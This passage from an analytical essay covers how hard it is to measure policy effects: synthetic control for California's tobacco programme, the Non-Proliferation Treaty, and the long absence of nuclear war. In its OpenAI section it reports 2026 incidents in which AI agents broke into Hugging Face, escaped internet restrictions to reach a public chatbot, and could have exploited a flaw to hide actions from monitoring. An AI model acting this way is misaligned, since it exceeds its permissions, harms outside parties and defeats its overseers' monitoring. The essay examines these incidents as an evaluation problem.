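Smoking was already falling faster in California than elsewhere, so the older trend probably accounts for part of the 17.9 packs. But the national average includes states such as Massachusetts, which adopted similar programmes in the 1990s, and their success makes California's look smaller. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the formula does not show which is larger.

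### Synthetic control

Abadie and colleagues therefore built a better comparison out of several states. They excluded those that had adopted large tobacco programmes or raised their cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, which left 38. A computer then looked for the weighted average of those states that came closest to California before 1989 in cigarette sales, prices, beer consumption and other predictors of smoking. Five states received any weight:

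effect = California's sales − (0.334 × Utah + 0.234 × Nevada + 0.199 × Montana + 0.164 × Colorado + 0.069 × Connecticut)

This "synthetic California" followed the real one closely for 19 years. In 1988 its sales were 91.6 packs per person, compared with 90.1 in the real state. After the programme began, real sales fell below synthetic sales by an average of almost 20 packs per person a year between 1989 and 2000, a reduction of about a quarter. In 2000 the gap was 26 packs. An earlier study that compared California with the rest of the country found an effect of about 14 packs by 1997, compared with 24 using the synthetic comparison.

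To see whether chance could produce such a gap, Abadie and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the other 38 states, as if that state had adopted the programme in 1988. For every state, including California, they divided the size of the gap after 1988 by its size before. California had the highest ratio. If the programme had no effect and California were like a state picked at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 39, or 2.6 per cent.

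This is much stronger evidence than Ribicoff had, but it takes a lot of data. The California dataset in Mendez's *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences (SDID) in Stata* has 1,209 yearly observations, of which only 12 come from a place and time with the programme. The rest help estimate what would have happened without it. Abadie and colleagues end their analysis in 2000 because tobacco measures were spreading to so many states by then that few good comparisons remained.

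The method cannot match a place that is more extreme than all the others. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of the 38 states in every year before 1989, so no weighted average of other states could reproduce its record. A technology more dangerous than any earlier one would pose the same problem, because no combination of reactors, genomes and computers would be a good stand-in for it.

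### Where the repairs break down

A new technology usually has too short a record to project forward. The record of what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) do without permission is especially short. The earliest incident on OpenAI's public list dates from January, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). A few months of data cannot show how much the number of incidents usually varies, and outcomes so rare that they have never occurred have no record at all.

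Researchers may also lack a comparison group. If an international agreement stopped AI from helping someone start a pandemic, countries that refused to join would benefit too. Researchers could still compare members with non-members on local matters, such as how many companies ran safety tests. But they could not use non-members to estimate how many pandemics would have happened without the agreement.

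Even when countries have different rules, one country's rule can affect accidents in another. Suppose that two countries each have 10 AI accidents a year, and one of them starts requiring safety tests. If companies sell the same tested product in both, accidents might fall to 6 in each. Difference-in-differences gives (6 − 10) − (6 − 10) = 0, although the rule prevented eight accidents a year. If companies instead move their riskiest work to the other country, accidents might fall to 6 in the first and rise to 14 in the second. The formula then gives (6 − 10) − (14 − 10) = −8, although the total number of accidents has not changed.

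People also react to rules before the rules take effect. If AI companies normally begin 10 large training runs a quarter, they might begin 14 in the last quarter before a limit takes effect and 6 in the next. A before-and-after comparison would show a fall of eight, although the companies had only started four runs earlier than planned. Abadie and colleagues recommend starting the "after" period at the first moment people could have reacted. That moment is hard to date for a law that legislators have debated for years, and starting the period earlier leaves an even shorter "before" record.

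Finally, the technology may change while researchers are measuring it. A cigarette in 2000 was much like one in 1970, but OpenAI was testing agents from its GPT-5.6 Sol family in June 2026, and by October its main model was the more advanced GPT-6 Astra. A new model can have new abilities to cause harm and better training against using them, so the old model's record is a poor basis for predicting how often the new one would have misbehaved under the old rules.

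The effects of some AI policies can still be measured. If one city restricts the use of AI in hiring, researchers can compare the people hired there with those hired in similar cities, and legislators can make this easier by designing laws with measurement in mind. A sceptic needs to do more than point out that nobody ran a randomised experiment. Campbell and Ross regarded a study as valid until someone proposed a plausible rival explanation and said in which direction it would distort the result. That is a fair demand to make of sceptics, and the training pauses at OpenAI in 2026 show what it takes to meet it.

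### OpenAI's training pauses as an evaluation problem

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for success at tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also isolated risky work from the internet, extended its monitoring and trained its models more broadly against unsafe behaviour.

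On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company then paused training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

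The August pause was meant to give engineers time to improve the safeguards, and it had ended by the time of the September incident. The incident therefore doesn't prove that the pause failed. Without the pause, there might have been five such incidents by 20 September, or a more serious one. But the incident does refute the claim that the August measures made such escapes impossible.

One could also argue that the pause helped, since reaching a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into another company, but regression to the mean is the obvious rival explanation. OpenAI paused because of the Hugging Face break-in, which in early October it still considered its agents' most severe unauthorised activity, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The next incident to come to light was likely to be milder whatever the company did, just as Connecticut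 was likely to have fewer road deaths in 1956 than in 1955.

The number of incidents also depends on how much the agents run. On 18 August, many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems, so a quiet few weeks might reflect less activity rather than better safeguards. A fair comparison would use incidents per thousand hours of agent activity, much as road-safety researchers use deaths per mile driven. Even if that rate fell, it would not show how much the pause, the isolation, the monitoring and the extra training each contributed, because they all came within weeks of one another.

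### Counting incidents while disclosure changes

OpenAI also changed how it looks for incidents. Before August, it did not monitor all of the training and other work in which models used tools. It then required monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. With more monitoring, OpenAI will find more incidents even if the agents behave no worse. It is also searching about 50 petabytes of past activity, which it said could take months, so the count for earlier periods may keep rising too.

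OpenAI also changed its disclosure policy. On 16 September, it committed to being open about agents' behaviour even before it had determined how serious the risk was, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* (2026). By then its records contained dozens of incidents. By 26 September it had sent warnings to more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Its public list later reached 19 incidents. These figures count different things, so plotting them as a single series would show a false trend.

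The same list of incidents can support opposite conclusions, depending on which dates an analyst uses. Financiarul reports that most of the 19 incidents took place in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or published them months later. Incidents therefore seem to become more common after the August pause if the analyst sorts them by publication date, but less common if she sorts them by when they happened.

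The second pattern could be a product of slow discovery. Suppose that 10 incidents happen every month, and that the company discovers two of them in the same month and two more in each later month until it has found them all. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | May | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
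| Incidents known by the end of October | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The number of known incidents falls by 80 per cent although nothing has changed. OpenAI's agents may really have behaved better after August, but nobody can tell from the list until the company has searched the later months as thoroughly as the earlier ones. Some incidents may never appear on the list. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

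If regulators or customers judged companies by how many incidents they reported, the counts would become even less reliable. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, warned that administrators will sabotage a measurement system that threatens them personally, and he wanted researchers to evaluate policies rather than administrators. An AI company that expects punishment for a high count has a reason to search less carefully, so a comparison between companies might favour the one that searched least.

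A test inside the company could avoid many of these problems. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Engineers could run the same agents many times in copies of the old and new environments and compare how often they escape. Unlike Connecticut, software can be copied, so this would come close to observing both Y₁ and Y₀. The test would measure how the new safeguards perform against those agents under those conditions, not how many real incidents the pause prevented. The agent that escaped in September exploited a configuration error, and a carefully prepared copy might not contain such an error.

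## Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused nuclear restraint

Nobody can test whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused nuclear restraint by rerunning the past half-century without it, the way engineers can run the same software with and without a safeguard. The treaty came into force in 1970 and recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities in return for access to civil nuclear technology. Gibbons notes that people who want to govern AI are now looking to this treaty for lessons.

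The usual case for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's success is that President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, yet only nine have them today. Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) took the treaty's record as proof that "multilateral agreements can work to make the world safer".

### Why Kennedy's forecast is a poor counterfactual

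The treaty's effect on the number of nuclear states today is:

effect = 9 − Y₀

Y₀ is the number of states that would have nuclear weapons today if the treaty had never existed. People who credit the treaty with restraint use Kennedy's forecast as Y₀, which gives an effect of −6 to −16 states.

Kennedy's figure is a weak guide to Y₀. He was warning of a bad outcome while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, not predicting the most likely one. Even an excellent forecast made in 1963 would not have isolated the treaty's effect, because alliances, the cost of weapons programmes and the politics of many countries also changed in the following years.

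A bigger problem is that most of the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the facts opened too early for the treaty to be the main explanation. In 1973, when the decade he forecast ended, six states had the bomb: the five that the treaty recognises and, by most accounts, Israel. That was at least nine fewer than he forecast, but the treaty had been in force for only three years, and West Germany, Italy and Japan had not yet ratified it. All three had signed by 1970 and may have held back in anticipation, so the treaty could deserve some credit for those years. If it made a large difference, it probably did so in later decades, which Kennedy's forecast did not cover.

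### Other reasons for giving up the bomb

A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval carried in Russian and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarised in Romanian, reviews the states that gave up or lost their weapons programmes. It finds that international institutions often mattered less than superpower pressure or cost. The table lists the article's explanations and adds the year each state became a full member of the treaty.

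| Main cause, according to the article | State | What happened | Joined the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pressure | South Korea | Washington offered protection and trade, and threatened to end military support | 1975 |
| American pressure | Taiwan | The same mixture of offers and threats | 1970 |
| Cost | Sweden | The government judged the programme too expensive | 1970 |
| Cost | Switzerland | The same | 1977 |
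| Change of political system | Argentina | A new democracy turned to cooperation with its neighbours | 1995 |
| Change of political system | Brazil | The same | 1998 |
| Change of political system | South Africa | It built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending | 1991 |
| Force | Iraq | Israeli aircraft bombed its nuclear facilities | 1969 |
| Force | Syria | The same | 1969 |

The last column shows that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa changed course before they joined, so membership cannot have caused their decisions, although the prospect of membership may have made the change more attractive. Iraq, Syria and Libya were already members when they worked on their programmes in secret, so their promises did not stop them from trying. Libya gave up its programme after long American and British pressure.

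South Korea is harder to classify because it ratified the treaty in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to drop its weapons plans. The treaty gave the Americans a ready-made promise to demand and inspectors to check it, and South Korea could accept a rule that covered most of the world more easily than an order from its ally. The United States might have extracted an equally firm promise without the treaty, in which case the treaty added nothing. But the treaty and the pressure might each have failed without the other, in which case it makes no sense to ask which deserves the credit.

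The rival explanations are also causal claims, and some are disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to start a secret, much more determined weapons programme. If she is right, the attack delayed one route to an Iraqi bomb but encouraged another, so doubting that the treaty restrained Iraq is not a reason to assume that the bombing did.

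Four states outside the original five have built the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The *Foreign Affairs* article concludes from such cases that the treaty and its inspectors could do almost nothing to stop a state that was determined to have the bomb and could withstand outside pressure. However, three of the four were never members, so their bombs suggest that governments that want the bomb tend to stay out of the treaty, not that the treaty has no effect on those that join.

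### Who joins a treaty

Supporters can point to the treaty's impressive record among its members. More than 190 countries have signed, only North Korea has left, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by CSIS, a research centre in Washington. If North Korea is counted as outside the treaty, five states are outside it, and all of them except South Sudan have nuclear weapons.

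Part of this contrast follows from the treaty's wording. The treaty recognises only states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so any other state with nuclear weapons has to give them up to join, as South Africa did. This rule keeps states with nuclear weapons out of the treaty, whether or not staying out affects a state's chances of building them.

The rest of the contrast may come from self-selection, meaning that states that choose to join differ from those that don't. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance may therefore reflect a treaty's modest requirements rather than its influence on states.

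Suppose there are 100 states and a treaty that has no effect. Ninety of the states have little interest in building a nuclear weapon, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. All ninety join. The other ten are very interested, and each has a 50 per cent chance. Only two of them join.

| | States | Chance of building a bomb | Expected number that build one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members with little interest | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |
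| Interested members | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| **All members** | 92 | about 2% | 1.9 |
| **Non-members (all interested)** | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |

Non-members are about 24 times as likely as members to build a bomb, even though the treaty has had no effect. The expected number of new nuclear states is 5.9 with or without it.

If researchers could see which states were interested, they could compare the two interested members with the eight interested non-members and correctly find no difference in the chances. But they would still have only two members to study. Suppose instead that the treaty cut an interested member's chance of building a bomb from 50 to 10 per cent. The rate for all members would then fall only from about 2.1 to 1.2 per cent. If the treaty had no effect, there would still be a one in four chance that neither interested member built a bomb, so a clean record among members would be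 weak evidence that the treaty works.

In practice, nobody can see which states want nuclear weapons, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why the records don't show it. Some governments join the treaty because they never wanted the bomb and give up nothing by joining. Others want it but join because allies press them to, because they hope for civil nuclear technology or because they fear becoming outcasts. Inspections and the threat of sanctions then make a weapons programme too difficult for them. Both kinds will say that they never wanted the bomb, because admitting to an interest would attract suspicion.

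A government may also join the treaty sincerely and be replaced by one that wants the bomb. The new leaders could withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would alert every country that might try to stop them. Self-selection is a weaker objection to this kind of effect, because even if no state that joined in 1970 was interested in the bomb, some have since had governments that were, and the treaty may have restrained them.

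Researchers had already debated self-selection in a case with much better data. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that accepting an International Monetary Fund obligation not to restrict payments for trade and similar transactions made countries less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the countries that accepted were already the ones most likely to comply, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared when she accounted for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded the same year by pairing countries that had accepted with similar ones that had not, and they still found an effect.

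They disagreed largely about how to handle differences between countries that nobody had measured. Pairing works well if the researcher has recorded every important difference. Von Stein tried to account for unrecorded differences as well, but the method required assumptions about how those differences behave, and Simmons and Hopkins did not think the assumptions were safe.

### The best evidence that the treaty mattered

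By 2016, 13 statistical studies had looked for a link between the treaty and the spread of nuclear weapons. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The studies all depend on much the same few countries, so they are not 13 independent tests. With so few cases, a study can also easily miss a real effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tallied those studies in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), then made what CSIS considers the most advanced attempt so far to deal with self-selection. Their unit of analysis is the country-year, so Brazil in 1980 and Brazil in 1981 are separate observations. Their statistical model uses several variables, including an estimate of how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched members' country-years with non-members' country-years that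 the model rated as very similar. In the invented example above, this means comparing the interested members with the interested non-members and leaving out most of the 90 states that never cared.

In the matched sample, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. They also found that members were less likely to acquire the bomb.

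The main objection is that a hidden difference between the matched countries might explain the gap. In 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered a similar objection, that some unknown trait caused people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, by calculating how large the hidden difference would have to be. The same calculation applies here. Non-members were 6.65 ÷ 1.14 ≈ 5.8 times as likely as members to pursue the bomb. If membership had no effect, a hidden trait that a country either has or lacks could explain this ratio only if it was at least 5.8 times as common among non-members as among members and also made a country at least 5.8 times as likely to pursue the bomb.

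A secret wish for the bomb could meet both conditions. Suppose it was present in 40 per cent of the non-member country-years and 5 per cent of the member ones. If governments with the wish pursued the bomb in 16.1 per cent of years, and other governments in 0.35 per cent, a useless treaty would produce Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures:

non-members: 0.40 × 16.1% + 0.60 × 0.35% ≈ 6.65%

members: 0.05 × 16.1% + 0.95 × 0.35% ≈ 1.14%

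(The shares and the two rates are illustrative.) A model built to match similar countries is unlikely to have missed an eightfold difference, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also indicate that only a large hidden factor could reverse their finding. But leaving out a government's desire for the bomb is unusually risky, because that desire affects both whether it joins the treaty and whether it builds a weapon, and governments work hard to conceal it.

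Concealment can also bias the estimate in the other direction. If governments with secret nuclear ambitions join because they are under pressure, or because membership makes them look innocent, then members want the bomb more than they appear to. In that case, the treaty restrained them more than estimated.

Other objections concern the data. Weapons programmes are secret, so historians disagree about which states had one and when it began and ended, and a few changes of coding can alter the result. For example, the claim that no member of the treaty has ever acquired the bomb depends on how North Korea is coded. North Korea did much of the work towards its bomb as a member, and in the 1990s American intelligence agencies suspected that it already had enough plutonium for one or two weapons. The claim holds if the coder dates North Korea's success to its 2006 test, when it was no longer a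 member, but not if the coder dates it to the 1990s.

Comparable non-members have also become scarce, as states without tobacco programmes did after 2000. Most of the world has joined the treaty, and the few states still outside it are unusual. The matched comparison must therefore rely heavily on the treaty's first decades, and it is less informative about the past 20 years.

Finally, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated the effect of joining the treaty, not the effect of the treaty's existence. A state that never joins may still forgo nuclear weapons because inspectors have reassured it about its neighbours. Optimists consider this exchange of information one of the treaty's main benefits. If the treaty works this way, it also restrains non-members, so comparing them with members misses part of its effect.

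CSIS considers the results strong evidence that the treaty had a large effect, provided that hidden differences between the matched countries are limited. It also suggests that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", a term the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke used for questions that not even an ideal experiment could answer. That term is too strong here, because choosing the treaty's members by lottery would be an ideal experiment. Nobody can run that lottery, but researchers might find a substitute in a historical accident that led certain countries to join and had no other influence on their nuclear plans. None has turned up so far, and the obvious candidates fail. Pressure from an ally, for example, affects both whether a country joins and whether it pursues nuclear weapons.

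The evidence makes it more likely than not that the treaty reduced the number of governments that tried to build the bomb. The size of the difference, sixfold, is much less certain than its direction.

### Whether the comparison flatters the nuclear regime

The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that people who take nuclear governance as a model for AI view it too favorably. It describes a regime that was always incomplete and that depended on the nuclear powers' cooperation and readiness to use force. Even those powers did not always cooperate, since China and France joined the treaty only in 1992. The article adds that the absence of nuclear war owed much to luck.

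This is a fair correction to the success story, since a list of contented members overstates what the treaty did, but the article's own evidence understates it. The article discusses states that started weapons programmes, or at least seriously considered them, because those states have a nuclear history to examine. A treaty that worked well would have its largest effect on governments that thought briefly about a bomb, saw that it would mean deceiving inspectors and losing foreign reactor fuel, and dropped the idea. Such cases leave few records, so the article's list could not include them.

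The article's claim about determined states is also compatible with Fuhrmann and Lupu's result. A treaty can fail to stop Pakistan or North Korea and still lead to restraint in countries where the cabinet was divided, or where the generals wanted a bomb and the finance ministry didn't. That effect would show up in an average over thousands of country-years but not in a history of the most dramatic cases.

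Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the regime as essentially an export cartel for nuclear materials, which supplies countries that want reactors and refuses those that want bombs. If they are right, the suppliers' control over scarce goods was the decisive cause of restraint, and the promises in the treaty mattered mainly as a condition of sale. The statistics cannot separate these causes, because a state that joined the treaty made the promise, accepted the inspectors and gained better access to the suppliers at the same time.

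### What follows for a non-proliferation treaty for AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement modelled on the treaty, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could possess powerful AI chips. The nuclear record partly supports this idea. It shows that nearly every state will sign an unequal bargain, in which a few keep what the rest renounce, if the rest get something valuable in return. It also suggests that a promise combined with inspections and penalties can restrain some undecided governments.

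The record does not show that the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear states down to nine, so it cannot support the argument that an AI treaty would keep advanced AI in a few hands. Nobody knows how many states would have nuclear weapons without the treaty, or how much of its effect depended on American pressure. An AI treaty could not count on similar backing. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, but neither the American nor the Chinese leader had endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch.

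Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is exactly right, and joining the nuclear treaty cut the chance of pursuing the bomb by five sixths, an AI treaty that restrained its members equally well could achieve much less, because more of the states that want the technology might stay outside it. In the invented example, 90 of 100 states had little interest in the bomb, so the treaty could attract 92 members while requiring little of most of them. Many more governments want powerful AI, which could bring growth as well as military strength. If 60 of 100 states wanted it and one in five of those joined, as before, along with the other 40, the treaty would have 52 members and leave 48 interested states outside.

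Horowitz and Kahn point out that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so a state either has the bomb or does not. The value of AI rises by degrees, so a treaty on AI would have to draw a line at some level of capability or computing power, and developers might soon reach the forbidden capability with fewer chips. Nuclear inspectors did not face that problem in the same form. Chips are also harder to control than uranium.

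The Non-Proliferation Treaty was designed to stop additional states from getting the bomb. It obliged the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but let them keep their weapons in the meantime, and the combined American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. The treaty's history is therefore more relevant to preventing a dozen more countries from acquiring dangerous AI than to restraining the leading American and Chinese developers, whose position resembles that of the exempted powers. Even a perfect record of non-proliferation would be very little evidence about whether a similar treaty could restrain those developers.

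## What eighty-one years without nuclear war show

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Many people conclude that something must have worked, though they disagree about what. Digi24 describes the traditional account, which credits arms talks, hotlines, warnings and careful deterrence between Washington and Moscow. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* calls the absence of thermonuclear war "the most important nonevent in human history" and says nobody really knows the reason for it.

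### Why nobody has used the bomb again

The most common explanation is deterrence, the idea that a leader who expects nuclear retaliation has little to gain from striking. The historian John Lewis Gaddis attributed the "long peace" of the Cold War partly to nuclear weapons. According to E-International Relations, he thought they made it hard for Soviet or American leaders to feel the optimism that usually precedes a war. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the stronger claim that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero", according to *Waltzing to Armageddon?* in The National Interest.

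In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Mueller pointed out that crediting the bomb with keeping the peace assumes there would have been a war without it. He gave four other reasons for peace. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who remembered it wanted another. The United States and the Soviet Union were both fairly content with what they controlled. Soviet ideology favoured subversion and revolution over open war. Leaders on both sides also believed that a small conflict could grow into a long and ruinous one, with or without nuclear weapons. Even if the Soviet army had been able to overrun Western Europe, Mueller argued, American industry would eventually have worn it down. Stalin knew how much American factories could produce, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks and 16 million pairs of boots during the Second World War.

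Whether the long peace needs a special explanation depends partly on how unusual it was. The political scientist Jack Levy calculated that, judging by the previous five centuries, the great powers had about a 0.5 per cent chance of going 44 years without a war among themselves. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, looked instead at pairs of major powers. They counted 2,660 peaceful years across all pairs between 1816 and 2000, and about a third of those years began a run of at least 42 peaceful ones. Britain and France, for example, avoided war from 1816 to 1940 despite arms races and fears of invasion. The two figures measure different things, since a single pair can keep the peace more easily than a whole group. But the question of why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other concerns a single pair, and for a pair, four decades of peace are much less remarkable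 than Levy's figure suggests.

Mueller was explaining why there was no third world war. His explanation does not cover smaller wars, such as those in Korea and Vietnam, in which the United States fought enemies without nuclear weapons of their own. Several American leaders of the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become as acceptable as any others. They did not, and Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes this to a taboo, a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. She traces the taboo largely to protest movements, the UN and states without the bomb, which pressed for a ban while the American government resisted one. Tannenwald (1999) had already argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* that deterrence alone was "either wrong or incomplete" as an explanation.

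One of her main examples is Eisenhower's decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea. As Goddard and Larkin (2024) summarise it in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, many officials thought the weapons could halt the Chinese, but concern about public reaction at home and abroad held the president back. A sceptic can reply that a president who fears public anger is still weighing consequences, much as he would if he feared retaliation.

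Researchers have tried to separate moral from practical motives with survey experiments. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical nuclear attack on al-Qaeda and found little sign of moral restraint. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the experiment with added questions and arguments about ethics and law, and found that norms against targeting civilians had a significant effect. These surveys of the public don't establish Eisenhower's own motives in 1953.

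Several explanations fit the 81 years without nuclear war, but they imply different futures. Goddard and Larkin consider what might happen as states acquire precise nuclear weapons that do less damage.

| What has prevented nuclear use | What precise, less destructive weapons would do |
|---|---|
| Fear of enormous damage from retaliation | Make use more likely, since the damage would be smaller |
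| Belief that the other side really would retaliate | Keep use unlikely, since a smaller threat is easier to believe |
| A taboo on all nuclear weapons | Keep use unlikely, since they are still nuclear |
| Moral objection to killing civilians | Make use more likely, since fewer civilians would die |

An official who knows only that deterrence or morality worked in the past therefore can't tell whether the new weapons are dangerous.

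Other scholars emphasise luck. Sagan expects deterrence to break down eventually in South Asia, The National Interest reports. Pelopidas (2020) argues in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* that political and military leaders have long acknowledged the role of luck, but scholars have failed to account for it. Luck does not compete with the other explanations as they compete with one another, because crediting luck means saying that the risk was considerable and things happened to go well. If deterrence cut the yearly risk of nuclear war from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, for example, the world would still have needed some luck to get through 81 years.

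### The arithmetic of zero events

To see how much luck, suppose that the risk of nuclear war is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. (This calculation and those that follow are illustrative.) If the yearly risk is p, then:

chance of 81 quiet years = (1 − p)⁸¹

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
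| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 5% | 2% |

The usual 95 per cent standard rules out a yearly risk of nuclear war only if that risk would give less than a 5 per cent chance of eighty-one years without one. Any yearly risk from zero to about 3.6 per cent is therefore consistent with the record. That range includes both a world where nuclear war never happens and one where the average wait for it is about 28 years. If we count only from 1949, when the Soviet test made a two-sided nuclear war possible, the upper limit rises to 3.8 per cent.

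The record is even less useful for distinguishing between two moderate risks. The chance of eighty-one years without nuclear war is 67 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent and 44 per cent if it is 1 per cent, so the record favours the lower figure by only 1.5 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 60 per cent, and would need a total of about 595 years without nuclear war to reach odds of 20 to 1.

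This makes it very hard to see the effect of a policy. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose we want to know whether it cut the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent or did nothing. The 63 years without nuclear war since then are about 1.4 times as likely if the hotline cut the risk as if it did nothing, which would raise a 50 per cent belief that it worked to 58 per cent. Those years would equally support the claim that a treaty signed or a doctrine adopted at about the same time had halved the risk.

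Yet a policy that halved the risk would be extremely valuable, since it would raise the chance of avoiding nuclear war over 81 years from 44 to 67 per cent. A lack of visible evidence that such a policy works is therefore no reason to abandon it.

The risk has surely not been constant. John F. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If 1962 carried a risk of one in three and each of the other 80 years only 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding war was 62 per cent, about the same as with a steady risk of 0.6 per cent a year. Counting years without war cannot distinguish these two histories, but they call for different policies. In the first, avoiding war depends almost entirely on preventing or managing a rare crisis, while in the second, everyday safeguards matter as much in calm years as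 in tense ones.

Past years are also a poorer guide if the people in charge have changed. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that many leaders of newer nuclear powers are less constrained by institutions or public opinion, so biases such as overconfidence can affect their decisions more.

### What near misses add

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, but they seem to have come close at times. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Two of the three senior officers on board thought a full attack had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. The third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused, according to *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* in Nautilus.

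In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

Because near misses are more common than wars, they seem to offer more data. The yearly risk of war that arises through near misses is:

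yearly risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss leads to war

Suppose historians have found 20 near misses since 1945, or about 0.25 a year. None led to war, so by the 95 per cent standard the chance that a near miss leads to war could be as high as 13.9 per cent. Multiplying the two numbers gives a yearly risk of up to 3.4 per cent, almost the same limit as before. If historians found 20 more near misses, the limit for each would fall to 7.2 per cent, but with twice as many of them the yearly limit would be 3.6 per cent. Simply counting near misses therefore adds almost nothing. To learn more, historians have to find out how close each one came to war.

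People disagree about what these years show because they can interpret the same event as luck or as safeguards working. Arkhipov may have prevented a nuclear war because he happened to be on that submarine, or perhaps he was there to provide the kind of second opinion a navy wants before anyone fires a nuclear weapon. Petrov was a thoughtful officer who might have been off duty that night, but he also had ground radar to check the satellites against.

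Former officials and later writers are similarly divided about the Cuban Missile Crisis. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". According to Hatfield's *Luck in war*, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary during the crisis, agreed that both sides had "lucked out". Donald Rumsfeld, a later defence secretary, credited victory in the Cold War as a whole to courage and resolve. Chatham House cites the crisis as evidence of how dangerous overconfidence can be. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that the United States and Russia now have much better procedures for preventing catastrophe than they had in 1962.

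The choice between these readings depends on how many barriers were left. Suppose an officer in Petrov's position had a one in two chance of passing on the false alarm as real. If three later checks would each have failed independently one time in ten, the chance of war was 0.5 × 0.1³, or 1 in 2,000. If there were no later checks, it was 1 in 2. Petrov's decision looks the same in both cases, so a historian would learn more from evidence of what his superiors would have done with a warning, such as their standing orders, training and handling of earlier alarms.

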